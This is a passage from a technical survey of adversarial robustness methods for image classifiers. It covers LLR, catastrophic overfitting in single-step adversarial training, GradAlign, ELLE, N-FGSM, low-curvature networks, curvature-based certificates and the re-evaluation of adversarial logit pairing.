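| 16 | around 0.1 | 86.78 | 46.14 |

A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of 2.3, so an error of around 10 means the gradient is almost useless for predicting the loss a few brightness levels away. This is gradient masking, because the network has learned a loss surface so curved that one or two steps miss the adversarial examples. Four steps were enough to prevent this, and another twelve added 0.23 points.

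### The LLR penalty

A small γ limits how much an attacker can raise the loss. To see this, add the linear prediction to the change in loss and subtract it again:

ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) = δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + [ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)]

By the triangle inequality, the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes. The bracket is never larger than γ, so for every δ within the budget

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x)

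CURE's theorem assumes a quadratic loss and measures perturbations by their Euclidean length. The LLR bound doesn't assume a quadratic loss, and it applies directly to the l-infinity budget. It still doesn't certify a network, because γ is a maximum over a huge space of perturbations and a search gives only a lower bound on it.

LLR adds both terms on the right-hand side to the ordinary loss:

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ*ᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

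where δ* is the point at which the search found the largest error, and λ and μ are weights.

Adversarial training searches for the point with the highest loss instead, which can differ from the point LLR finds. Suppose the loss along one pixel is 0.4 + 2t + 5t² and the perturbation budget is 0.2. Adversarial training would train the network on t = 0.2, where the loss is 1.0. The linear approximation gives a rise of 0.4 at that point, but the actual rise is 0.6, so the error is 0.2. The error is also 0.2 at t = −0.2, so LLR's search could equally stop there, even though the loss is only 0.2.

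LLR's search starts from a random point and takes gradient steps that increase the error. Apart from its sign, the gradient of the error is ∇ℓ(x + δ) − ∇ℓ(x), the same difference whose squared length CURE penalises at its one fixed point. Since ∇ℓ(x) does not change during the search, each step takes one new backward pass, as a PGD step does. LLR therefore saves computation only if it needs fewer steps. The weight update also requires extra computation, because it has to differentiate through ∇ℓ(x).

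The slope term in the objective penalises a loss that is steep but perfectly straight, which would have γ = 0 and still be easy to attack. With cross-entropy, a small γ already restricts the slope, because the loss can't fall below zero. If moving by δ raises a nearly straight loss by a large amount, moving by −δ must lower it by nearly as much, but the loss on a correctly classified image is already small. Therefore |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| ≤ ℓ(x) + γ. Qin and colleagues proved a related bound and tested the penalty with γ alone. Robust accuracy dropped only from 51.13% to 49.38% on CIFAR-10, but it dropped from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet, so the slope term is worth keeping in practice.

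### LLR's results

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, LLR gave a WideResNet-28-8 a robust accuracy of 51.13% under the strongest attack, against 48.79% for Qin and colleagues' own adversarially trained model. A deeper WideResNet-40-8 reached 52.81%, against 49.79%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the deeper model and measured a robust accuracy of 52.84%, making it the only deterministic model in their evaluation that did not fall below its reported figure.

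The ranking depends on the strength of the attack. Under a 20-step attack, the smaller adversarially trained network was ahead, with 56.76% against LLR's 54.24%. LLR's lead over the best competitor was also narrow under the stronger attack, where a published TRADES model with a different architecture kept 52.58%. The CIFAR-10 models also needed considerable computation, since they used 10 and 15 search steps, about as many as ordinary adversarial training.

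LLR saved training time on ImageNet, where Qin and colleagues trained a 152-layer residual network at 4/255 with two search steps and compared it with 30-step adversarial training. LLR kept 47.0% accuracy under attack and 72.7% on clean images, while adversarial training kept 39.7% and 69.2%. On 128 of Google's TPU cores, LLR took 7 hours and adversarial training took 36, a fivefold speed-up. The comparison somewhat favours LLR, because adversarial training with four attack steps had been almost as good as with 16 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet test also covered only 1,000 images and left out the strongest attack, which would have had to target each of 1,000 classes in turn. At 16/255 LLR had no advantage, with 6.1% accuracy under attack against 6.3% for adversarial training, and clean accuracy 12.9 points lower.

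Qin and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 with one or two steps, using γ without the slope term. This shows more directly what the penalty contributes.

| Training | Clean (%) | Strongest attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, one step | 88.45 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial training, two steps | 76.63 | 0.00 |
| LLR, one step | 93.03 | 1.60 |
| LLR, two steps | 90.46 | 44.50 |

LLR became robust with two search steps but not with one. The zero for two-step adversarial training is less conclusive, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a two-step model at the same budget without collapse. They used a step size of half the budget and a different learning-rate schedule, and their model was more robust than two-step LLR. At larger budgets, though, their two-step training also collapsed.

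### Catastrophic overfitting

The failure is harder to avoid when the training attack takes only one step, as FGSM does. A network trained on FGSM examples often gains robustness for many epochs and then loses all of it within one. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this catastrophic overfitting in 2020. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a case in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

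Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tracked gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. FGSM finds the best perturbation only if the gradient stays constant across the budget, so the training attack had stopped working by then.

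In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show how such a surface affects attacks by varying the length of the FGSM step against a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network had learned to correctly classify the points reached by a step of the usual length, but it misclassified points along the way.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find individual filters that caused the failure.

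As a remedy, Wong and colleagues started FGSM from a random point within the budget, took a slightly longer step and clipped the result back into the budget. Their method, RS-FGSM, works on CIFAR-10 for budgets up to 9/255 but leaves 0% accuracy at 10/255. They thought that random starts help by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every perturbation from ten-step PGD into a corner of the budget, where each pixel changes by the full 8/255. This reduced variety but not robust accuracy, which was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for unmodified PGD.

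Their simpler explanation was that clipping shortens the average perturbation, and that the gradient is more accurate over shorter distances. RS-FGSM's perturbations are about as long as those of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Plain FGSM reached 45.35% with that shorter step, almost the same as RS-FGSM's 45.60%. With the full step it reached 36.35%, even though they stopped training early to avoid the collapse.

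### GradAlign and ELLE

Shorter steps leave part of the budget undefended, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion kept the full step and penalised the loss of alignment instead. Their method, GradAlign, trains on FGSM examples and adds a multiple of

1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. If the two gradients are (3, 4) and (6, 8), the penalty is zero, although the slope has doubled. CURE would penalise that change. If the second gradient is (4, −3) instead, the penalty is 1. GradAlign thus targets the property that FGSM relies on, a stable gradient direction, and leaves it to the adversarial examples to keep the loss low. CURE and LLR were meant to replace adversarial training, whereas GradAlign makes a cheap form of it reliable.

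GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation size that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried, up to 32/255. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) reports 48.14% accuracy for GradAlign at 8/255 under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, about two points below ten-step adversarial training. But GradAlign makes FGSM training three times slower because it differentiates through input gradients.

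Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2024) set out to remove that expense in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*. Their penalty, ELLE, uses only loss values. It draws two random points a and b within the budget around the image, and a random number α between 0 and 1, and penalises

[ℓ((1 − α)a + αb) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b)]²

For a linear loss, the value at any point between a and b is the weighted average of the values at the ends, so the penalty is zero. For the loss 0.4 + 2t + 5t², take a at t = −0.2, b at t = 0.2 and α = 0.5. The average of the end values is 0.6 and the loss in the middle is 0.4, so the penalty is the squared difference, 0.04. ELLE needs three extra forward passes and no differentiation through gradients.

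The squared errors are tiny, so the penalty needs a large weight, and Teymourian and colleagues use 1,000. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba measured the same error on ImageNet networks. It averaged 0.0036 after ordinary training, 0.000019 after training with a gradient penalty and 0.000008 after adversarial training. Neither robust network was trained with a linearity penalty, so other methods can produce the same local linearity as a by-product. Part of the drop is automatic, because a loss that barely changes within the budget must be close to linear there.

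Both GradAlign and ELLE compare randomly chosen points. CURE avoids random directions because the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, and most random ones miss them. Random sampling might therefore make ELLE less dependable than a method such as LLR that searches for the worst point.

### Noise instead of a penalty

De Jorge and colleagues found a way to avoid the collapse in most settings without any penalty. Their method, N-FGSM, adds random noise η to the image and takes a full FGSM step from there:

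x′ = x + η + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x + η))

The noise changes each pixel by up to twice the budget, and N-FGSM does not clip the result back within it. At a budget of 8/255, the noise and the FGSM step together can change a pixel by as much as 24/255 during training. N-FGSM takes no more computation than plain FGSM training and a third as much as GradAlign. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, it matched or exceeded GradAlign's robust accuracy.

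This result contradicts the explanation that random starts work by shortening the perturbation. If the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, N-FGSM's perturbations are typically about 1.5 times as long as FGSM's, while RS-FGSM's are about 0.9 times as long. When de Jorge and colleagues lengthened the step without adding noise, accuracy under attack still fell to zero. Longer steps need more noise. With noise of up to one budget, accuracy was 49.68% for a step of 1.25 times the budget but collapsed for a step of 1.5 times.

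N-FGSM's success may still depend on linearity. When de Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around test images after training, the N-FGSM surface was smooth and resembled GradAlign's, while the surfaces from FGSM and RS-FGSM were distorted. They suggest that strong noise implicitly regularises the loss surface. The network has to classify images correctly from many starting points around each original, which makes it harder for the network to fit narrow pockets that only one step reaches. On this reading, single-step training needs a nearly linear loss but can obtain it without a penalty.

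Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at a similar method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the logits at the two points instead of the gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment and kept only the noise, which still prevented the collapse. Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found that high local linearity appeared to be sufficient but not necessary to prevent the collapse in a simple network, although a small network may not be representative of larger ones.

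De Jorge and colleagues had to change N-FGSM's settings for some of the largest perturbation budgets, including 16/255 on CIFAR-10 with a wide network, where they doubled the noise. GradAlign was harder to tune, and they found no competitive setting for it on SVHN with the same network from 6/255 upwards. All the single-step methods fell further behind ten-step adversarial training as the budget grew.

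On ImageNet, the collapse is less predictable. At 6/255, de Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM training collapse to 0.08%, while RS-FGSM kept 16.49% and N-FGSM 17.12%. At the same budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found that RS-FGSM lost its robustness after three epochs while plain FGSM did not collapse. They did not repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds because of the computation required, so chance may explain the disagreement.

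### The dispute since 2024

Later tests have weakened the case for using noise alone. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that N-FGSM still collapses at larger perturbation budgets, where GradAlign and ELLE give better robustness but need more computation. Teymourian and colleagues tested the methods on less familiar data, including PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue. On PathMNIST at 8/255, N-FGSM had 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ELLE stayed robust but needed substantially more time or memory. The team searched for better settings for the earlier methods and found none that worked on PathMNIST without a significant loss elsewhere.

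Their own method, SORA, measures linearity but does not penalise it. It compares the input gradient before the FGSM step with the gradient after it, which the weight update provides with almost no extra computation. When the two do not match, SORA shortens the next training step. It also varies the step length at random from pixel to pixel. SORA kept 35.54% on PathMNIST. On CIFAR-10 it almost always used the longest permitted step, which suggests that the loss there was already close to linear. CIFAR-10, on which researchers developed most of these methods, may be too easy a test of whether a method prevents the collapse.

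*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reprints benchmark figures that are less favourable to ELLE. They are AutoAttack accuracies in per cent at 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, and the multi-step model uses a running average of its weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
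|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62 | 25.37 ± 0.14 | 17.87 ± 0.19 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 21.21 ± 2.37 | 18.81 ± 0.21 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41 | 24.86 ± 0.46 | 18.79 ± 0.08 |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20 | 27.15 ± 0.04 | 20.47 ± 0.11 |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 50.49 ± 0.15 | 26.90 ± 0.17 | 19.77 ± 0.16 |

GradAlign and N-FGSM score nearly the same on CIFAR-10, and each leads by about half a point or more on one of the other datasets. ELLE's results on CIFAR-10 vary so widely that at least one run probably collapsed. The benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD, which hides some collapses. With this selection, even plain FGSM training scores 37.28% on CIFAR-10.

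Researchers also disagree about whether lost linearity causes the collapse or only accompanies it. Teymourian and colleagues found that gradient alignment began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged, so it is at least an early sign. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies another: before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. The proposed remedy, AAER, penalises such examples with almost no extra computation. On PathMNIST, however, AAER kept only 1.89% accuracy under attack in Teymourian and colleagues' tests. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns a hidden response to a trigger pattern in its training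 data, with the single-step perturbation acting as the trigger.

Pan studied the weights rather than the loss surface around each image. He saved checkpoints every 100 batches during FGSM training, along with a running average of the weights. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% in relative terms. The training loss therefore does little to push the optimiser back towards the robust weights.

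Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than eight points below its best. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, but four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about two hours for multi-step adversarial training.

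The resets failed with plain FGSM training because the averaged weights eventually lost their robustness too. They worked only when the training loss also penalised differences between the logits for the clean and attacked images. This penalty measures how quickly the network's output changes in the direction of the attack, so Pan's method still depends on an explicit smoothness penalty, though one that does not require differentiating through input gradients.

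## Networks built to have low curvature

CURE, LLR, GradAlign and ELLE all use penalties computed from the loss at points near the training images, so they don't constrain the network elsewhere. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues (2022) instead limited the curvature of each layer for every input, and called the result a low-curvature neural network (LCNN). They also changed the measure of curvature, because the input Hessian that CURE penalises depends on the size of the logits as well as the shape of the function.

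### Why the scale of the logits matters

Take a linear classifier with two classes, a weight vector w of length 1 and a score s = w·x that is positive for the correct class. Its logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), and the probability of the correct class is p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Differentiating the loss with respect to the input gives

length of the gradient = (1 − p)‖w‖

largest eigenvalue of the Hessian = p(1 − p)‖w‖²

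At a score of 2, the curvature is 0.105. Dividing the weights by 10 lowers the score to 0.2 and the curvature to 0.0025 without moving the decision boundary. A network can therefore reduce a curvature penalty just by shrinking its logits. Dividing the weights by 10 also raises the ordinary loss from 0.13 to 0.60, so whether training shrinks the logits depends on the strength of the penalty.

Srinivas and colleagues proposed normalised curvature, the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm:

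C_f(x) = ‖∇²f(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

Here the Hessian norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, not the perturbation budget. Multiplying f by any number multiplies both norms by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. For example, the logit gap 0.34 − t − 2t² has a second derivative of size 4 and a slope of size 1 at t = 0. Dividing the gap by 10 reduces these to 0.4 and 0.1, and the ratio is still 4.

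The ratio works as intended on the logits, but Srinivas and colleagues apply it to the loss after the softmax, on the grounds that logit gradients can be unrelated to how a model behaves. Scaling the logits does not simply scale the loss, and for the linear classifier the ratio on the loss is p‖w‖, which still depends on the size of the weights.

| Weights | Score | Gradient of loss | Curvature of loss | Ratio on the loss | Ratio on the score | Distance to boundary |
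|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w/10 | 0.2 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 0.055 | 0 | 2 |
| w | 2 | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.88 | 0 | 2 |
| 10w | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 0 | 2 |

The table also contradicts a claim in the preprint version, *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), that the normalised curvature of the loss is always lower than that of the logits. The claim fails for a linear classifier, whose loss has some curvature even though its logits have none.

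Normalising does solve a different problem. With weights of 10w, the classifier is so certain that the gradient and the Hessian both nearly vanish, and the Hessian alone would make the steepest of the three classifiers look the flattest. Dividing by the gradient cancels the factor 1 − p that causes this. Srinivas and colleagues found, but did not explain, that gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times larger on test images than on training images, while the ratio hardly differed. The same cancellation probably explains this, because networks are usually much more certain about images they have trained on.

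### Limiting curvature layer by layer

For two functions of one variable, h(x) = f(g(x)), the chain rule gives

h″/h′ = (f″/f′) · g′ + g″/g′

The curvature of the outer function counts in proportion to the slope of the inner one. If g triples its input without bending it and f has a ratio of 2, the composition has a ratio of 6. Srinivas and colleagues extend this to a whole network. In the form their proof gives, the normalised curvature is at most the sum, over all layers, of

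width of the layer × its own curvature × product of the slopes of all earlier layers

Taking the largest value of each term over all possible inputs gives a bound that holds for every input and needs no training images to compute. Convolutions and other linear layers have no curvature, and activation functions usually have a slope of at most 1, which leaves only the curvature of the activations and the slope of the linear layers to control.

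For the activations, Srinivas and colleagues start from softplus with an adjustable sharpness β. Its normalised curvature never exceeds β, but at low β its value at zero becomes very large, and stacking layers makes this worse. They subtract that value, which gives the centred softplus:

s₀(x; β) = (1/β) · log[(1 + exp(βx)) / 2]

At high β this approaches ReLU, and at low β it approaches the straight line x/2. Training adjusts β separately for each layer.

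Spectral normalisation takes care of the convolutions and fully connected layers. It divides the weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any input, so the slope becomes exactly 1. Batch normalisation, which divides each channel by its standard deviation, is harder, because a channel with a small deviation gets strongly amplified. Forcing its slope down to 1 as well made training diverge or fail to start. Srinivas and colleagues therefore cap the slope at a value γ that each layer learns, and add to the loss

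λ_β · Σ β_i + λ_γ · Σ log γ_j

The theorem's upper bound on curvature multiplies the slopes, but their product grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the penalty adds their logarithms instead. This keeps training stable, but the penalty is no longer an upper bound on curvature and does not certify anything.

A training epoch took about 160 seconds, compared with 100 for an ordinary network and 500 for CURE or adversarial training. Most of the extra time went on spectral normalisation, which may have been unnecessary. In the preprint's ablations on a ResNet-18, spectral normalisation alone gave a curvature of 359, higher than the ordinary network's 271. The batch normalisation cap alone gave 66 and the centred softplus alone gave 57, both slightly lower than the full method's 69.

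### Robustness with and without adversarial training

Srinivas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and attacked it with PGD, limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbations. The table gives averages over two runs. "Gradient penalty" refers to double backpropagation. The first three numeric columns describe the loss on test images.

| Model | Gradient | Hessian | Normalised curvature | Clean (%) | Budget 0.1 (%) | Budget 0.2 (%) |
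|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4 | 37.6 | 16.1 |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.2 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 38.1 |
| LCNN + gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3 | 63.4 | 42.7 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5 | 61.3 | 39.0 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0 | 64.7 | 45.0 |

The LCNN has about a quarter of the ordinary network's normalised curvature but is hardly more robust. Shrunken logits probably do not explain the lower curvature, because they would normally have lowered the gradient too, and the gradient rose slightly.

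Srinivas and colleagues' own theory anticipates this. If the loss is roughly quadratic, moving the input a distance r changes it by at most

r‖∇f‖ · (1 + ½ r C_f)

With the average values from the table and r = 0.1, this comes to about 29 for the ordinary network and 10 for the LCNN. Both are far more than an attacker needs, since a network that gives all 100 classes equal probability has a loss of 4.6. The estimate is about 5 with the gradient penalty alone and 2 with both methods. It is a rough guide to robustness, because adversarial training is the most robust of the six even though its estimate is 3, higher than with both methods. The result is an upper bound on the change in loss, so it shows that a small gradient and low curvature together are enough for robustness. It does not show that low curvature is necessary, although Srinivas and colleagues present it that way.

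The budgets are also small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 1.74, almost nine times the largest budget here. The adversarial training was mild, with three attack steps and a budget of 0.1.

The preprint also reports tests with the targeted version of Auto-PGD and with Square Attack, but does not give the budget. Under Auto-PGD, the LCNN alone had 23.7% accuracy, against 22.1% for the ordinary network. Adding the gradient penalty raised this to 52.5%, compared with 55.2% for adversarial training, and all three methods together reached 59.2%. Square Attack was weaker than Auto-PGD on every model, so there is no sign of gradient masking. CURE with a gradient penalty gave the best result, 60.8%, but its clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower than that of adversarial training. On this evidence, penalising curvature near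 the training images worked better than building low curvature into the layers, although the layers need less computation.

### Activation curvature in adversarial training

An even simpler approach is to change only the activation function. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) did this in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, using networks trained against ten-step PGD at 8/255. Such networks suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy late in training keeps rising on the training images but falls on test images.

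One of their experiments used Swish, x · sigmoid(βx), which bends more sharply as β increases and approaches ReLU in the limit. Its second derivative peaks at β/2. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at the end of training, under 20-step PGD:

| β | Peak second derivative | Robust, training images (%) | Robust, test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 47.00 | 45.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 56.15 | 48.91 |
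| 2 | 1 | 69.65 | 49.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 83.00 | 49.92 |
| 10 | 5 | 89.20 | 50.63 |

Low curvature shrinks the gap between the columns from 38.6 points to 1.8, but it does this by lowering training accuracy, and test accuracy falls too. The benefit is clearer on CIFAR-100, where Swish with β = 1 finished training with 24.29% robust accuracy and ReLU with 18.81%. Stopping each run at its best point removed the difference (25.82% against 25.91%), so a gentler activation mainly replaces early stopping. The activation doesn't need to be smooth, since Leaky ReLU, which has a kink at zero but keeps some slope for negative inputs, also narrowed the gap as its two slopes became more alike.

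Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, extended the range to much sharper activations, with peak second derivatives of up to 50. They combined softplus, Swish and a third, related function with three forms of adversarial training, and tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose until the peak reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then declined. This agrees with the study in the table above, where the best Swish setting has a peak of 5.

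With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Swish reached 54.79% robust accuracy at a peak of 7, compared with 48.08% in its usual form and 51.37% for ReLU. The size of the gain is uncertain because Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once and tuned their own activations but not the standard ones. The peak also does not explain differences between other functions. ELU has a higher peak than GELU (1.0 against 0.8), but its robust accuracy was 8.6 points lower.

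Their explanation is that too little curvature leaves the network unable to represent complex functions, while too much sharpens the loss. However, they measured sharpness using the Hessian with respect to the weights, on networks that were not adversarially trained, so it is weak evidence of how the loss curves as the image changes.

### From a curvature bound to a certificate

A proven limit on curvature can guarantee that no small perturbation changes the answer. Let m be the gap between the correct logit and a rival at the image, g the length of that gap's gradient, and K a number that the gap's curvature never exceeds at any input. By the same argument as for the lower bound in the CURE theorem, the answer cannot change to that rival within a distance of

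(√(g² + 2Km) − g) / K

The certified radius is the smallest such value over all rival classes. This radius is proven rather than estimated because the bound K holds everywhere, whereas the CURE bound relies on a quadratic model of the loss.

A simpler certificate guarantees a radius of m/L, where L is the steepest slope of the gap anywhere (its Lipschitz constant). With m = 1 and L = 2, this radius is 0.5. If the slope at the image is 1 and K is 1, the curvature certificate gives 0.73. With the same m, L and slope, the curvature certificate gives the larger radius whenever K is below 4.

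Sahil Singla and Feizi developed a curvature certificate in 2020, in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*. According to Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, that method finds the radius by iterative optimisation, handles only networks with a single output, and would take too much computation on convolutional layers. Entesari and colleagues calculate K layer by layer instead. For an outer function f and an inner function g,

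K of the composition ≤ (K of g × L of f) + (K of f × L of g squared)

If no layer has a slope above 1, K is at most the sum of the layers' curvature limits. K is differentiable with respect to the weights, so the method adds it to the training loss.

They compared their method on CIFAR-10 with CRM and SLL, which both limit the network's slope. The certified accuracies below are the percentages of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under any perturbation within a Euclidean budget.

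| Network and method | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, CRM | 0.7 million | 58.57 | 36.25 | 18.36 | 7.37 |
| Convolutional, curvature | 0.7 million | 61.15 | 49.53 | 33.36 | 16.95 |
| Slope at most 1, SLL | 1 million | 57.2 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 26.5 |
| Slope at most 1, SLL + curvature | 1 million | 53.2 | 46.6 | 39.3 | 31.6 |
| Fully connected, CRM | 4 million | 60.63 | 42.73 | 24.75 | 12.6 |
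| Fully connected, curvature | 4 million | 62.1 | 52.09 | 40.8 | 29.17 |

The curvature term improved certified accuracy in every case, but the networks were small and had poor clean accuracy. The convolutional network reaches 79.95% with ordinary training, and training it for certification lowered that by almost 19 points. The largest perturbation budget corresponds to a length of only 0.42. The bounds also loosen as networks get deeper, a problem that certificates based on random noise avoid.

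Within these limits, the certificates are tight. For one fully connected network at a perturbation radius of 36/255, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of images, and the network still classified 48.46% correctly under a PGD attack. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, which are 1.3 points apart.

### Flat weights, flat inputs and flat boundaries

Researchers use "flat" for three different properties. Flatness in the weights, which Yu and colleagues measured, means that the loss changes little when the weights change and the image stays the same. Low input curvature describes how the loss behaves when the image changes and the weights stay fixed. A flat decision boundary is a nearly straight surface made up of the inputs where classes tie.

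The linear classifier has a flat boundary whatever the curvature of its loss. A score of 1 − ‖x‖² has a spherical boundary of radius 1, and multiplying the score by 10 changes the score's curvature but not the boundary. Sun (2026), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, estimates the boundary's curvature using only a classifier's outputs, and reports a statistical connection between this curvature and robustness across a wide range of classifiers. Boundary curvature alone doesn't determine robustness, however, because a flat boundary may still pass very close to an image.

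The flatness of the loss in the weights is related to its flatness in the input. Suppose the last layer multiplies a feature vector φ by a weight matrix W. Shifting the features by Δ changes the logits to W(φ + Δ). Replacing W with W + WΔφᵀ/‖φ‖² while keeping the features fixed gives the same logits. A loss that changes little under small changes to W therefore also changes little under small changes to the features.

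Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for flatness in the weights of the penultimate layer and used it to bound how much the loss can vary around an input. They proved that flatness guarantees robustness within a neighbourhood of the input, but not globally.

In their experiments, adversarial examples often lay in large flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. The logistic loss also has low curvature where the network is confidently wrong. Its curvature is 0.105 at scores of both 2 and −2, and it shrinks towards zero as the score moves further from the boundary in either direction, so low curvature does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

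Walter and colleagues also show that robustness beyond the neighbourhood requires the loss to curve sharply away from the data manifold, the region that natural images occupy. This is a problem for architectures such as the LCNN, which limit curvature at every input, including those where high curvature would help.

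## Adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet

Curvature and linearity penalties act on the loss, whereas logit methods act on the raw scores used to compute it. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed one of the best-known logit methods, adversarial logit pairing (ALP), in 2018. ALP still runs an attack at every training step, so it saves no computation compared with adversarial training. It was appealing because of a result on ImageNet, where adversarial training had seemed to fail. The same team also proposed clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which need less computation because they run no attack during training.

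### The pairing term

In adversarial training, nothing in the loss links a perturbed image x′ to the particular photograph x that it came from. ALP adds this link by penalising the distance between the two sets of logits. In the version that its designers mainly recommended, half of each training batch is clean and half is attacked, so the objective is

½ CE(x, y) + ½ CE(x′, y) + λ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

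where z(x) is the list of logits for x and λ is the weight of the pairing term. If a photograph has logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the attack changes them to 1, 1.5 and 0, the distance is √(1 + 0.25), or about 1.12.

Kannan and colleagues argued that a network trained to give similar logits to a clean image and its adversarial version would learn better internal representations. It would rely on features that the attack leaves intact, such as the position of a cat's ears, and ignore those that a small perturbation can change.

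The network can also lower the penalty in less useful ways. Dividing all the logits by ten cuts the distance to 0.11 without moving the decision boundary, although the cross-entropy terms work against this. The penalty also falls under gradient masking, where the training attack stops finding images with different logits even though such images still exist within the budget.

On ImageNet, ALP uses targeted attacks for both training and testing. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. Researchers often test ImageNet models with targeted attacks because many of the 1,000 classes are similar, and mistaking one breed of dog for another matters little for security.

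*Adversarial Logit Pairing* reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted PGD with a perturbation budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the previous state of the art. This budget is four times the usual one for ImageNet.

### The re-test

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a trained model that ALP's designers had released. They first ran the designers' evaluation code, changing only the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100, and accuracy fell sharply. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged.

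At 16/255, the targeted attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.6% and made it choose the attacker's randomly selected class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack, which only has to cause a mistake, reduced accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinary network also has roughly 0% accuracy at this budget, so ALP added almost no robustness.

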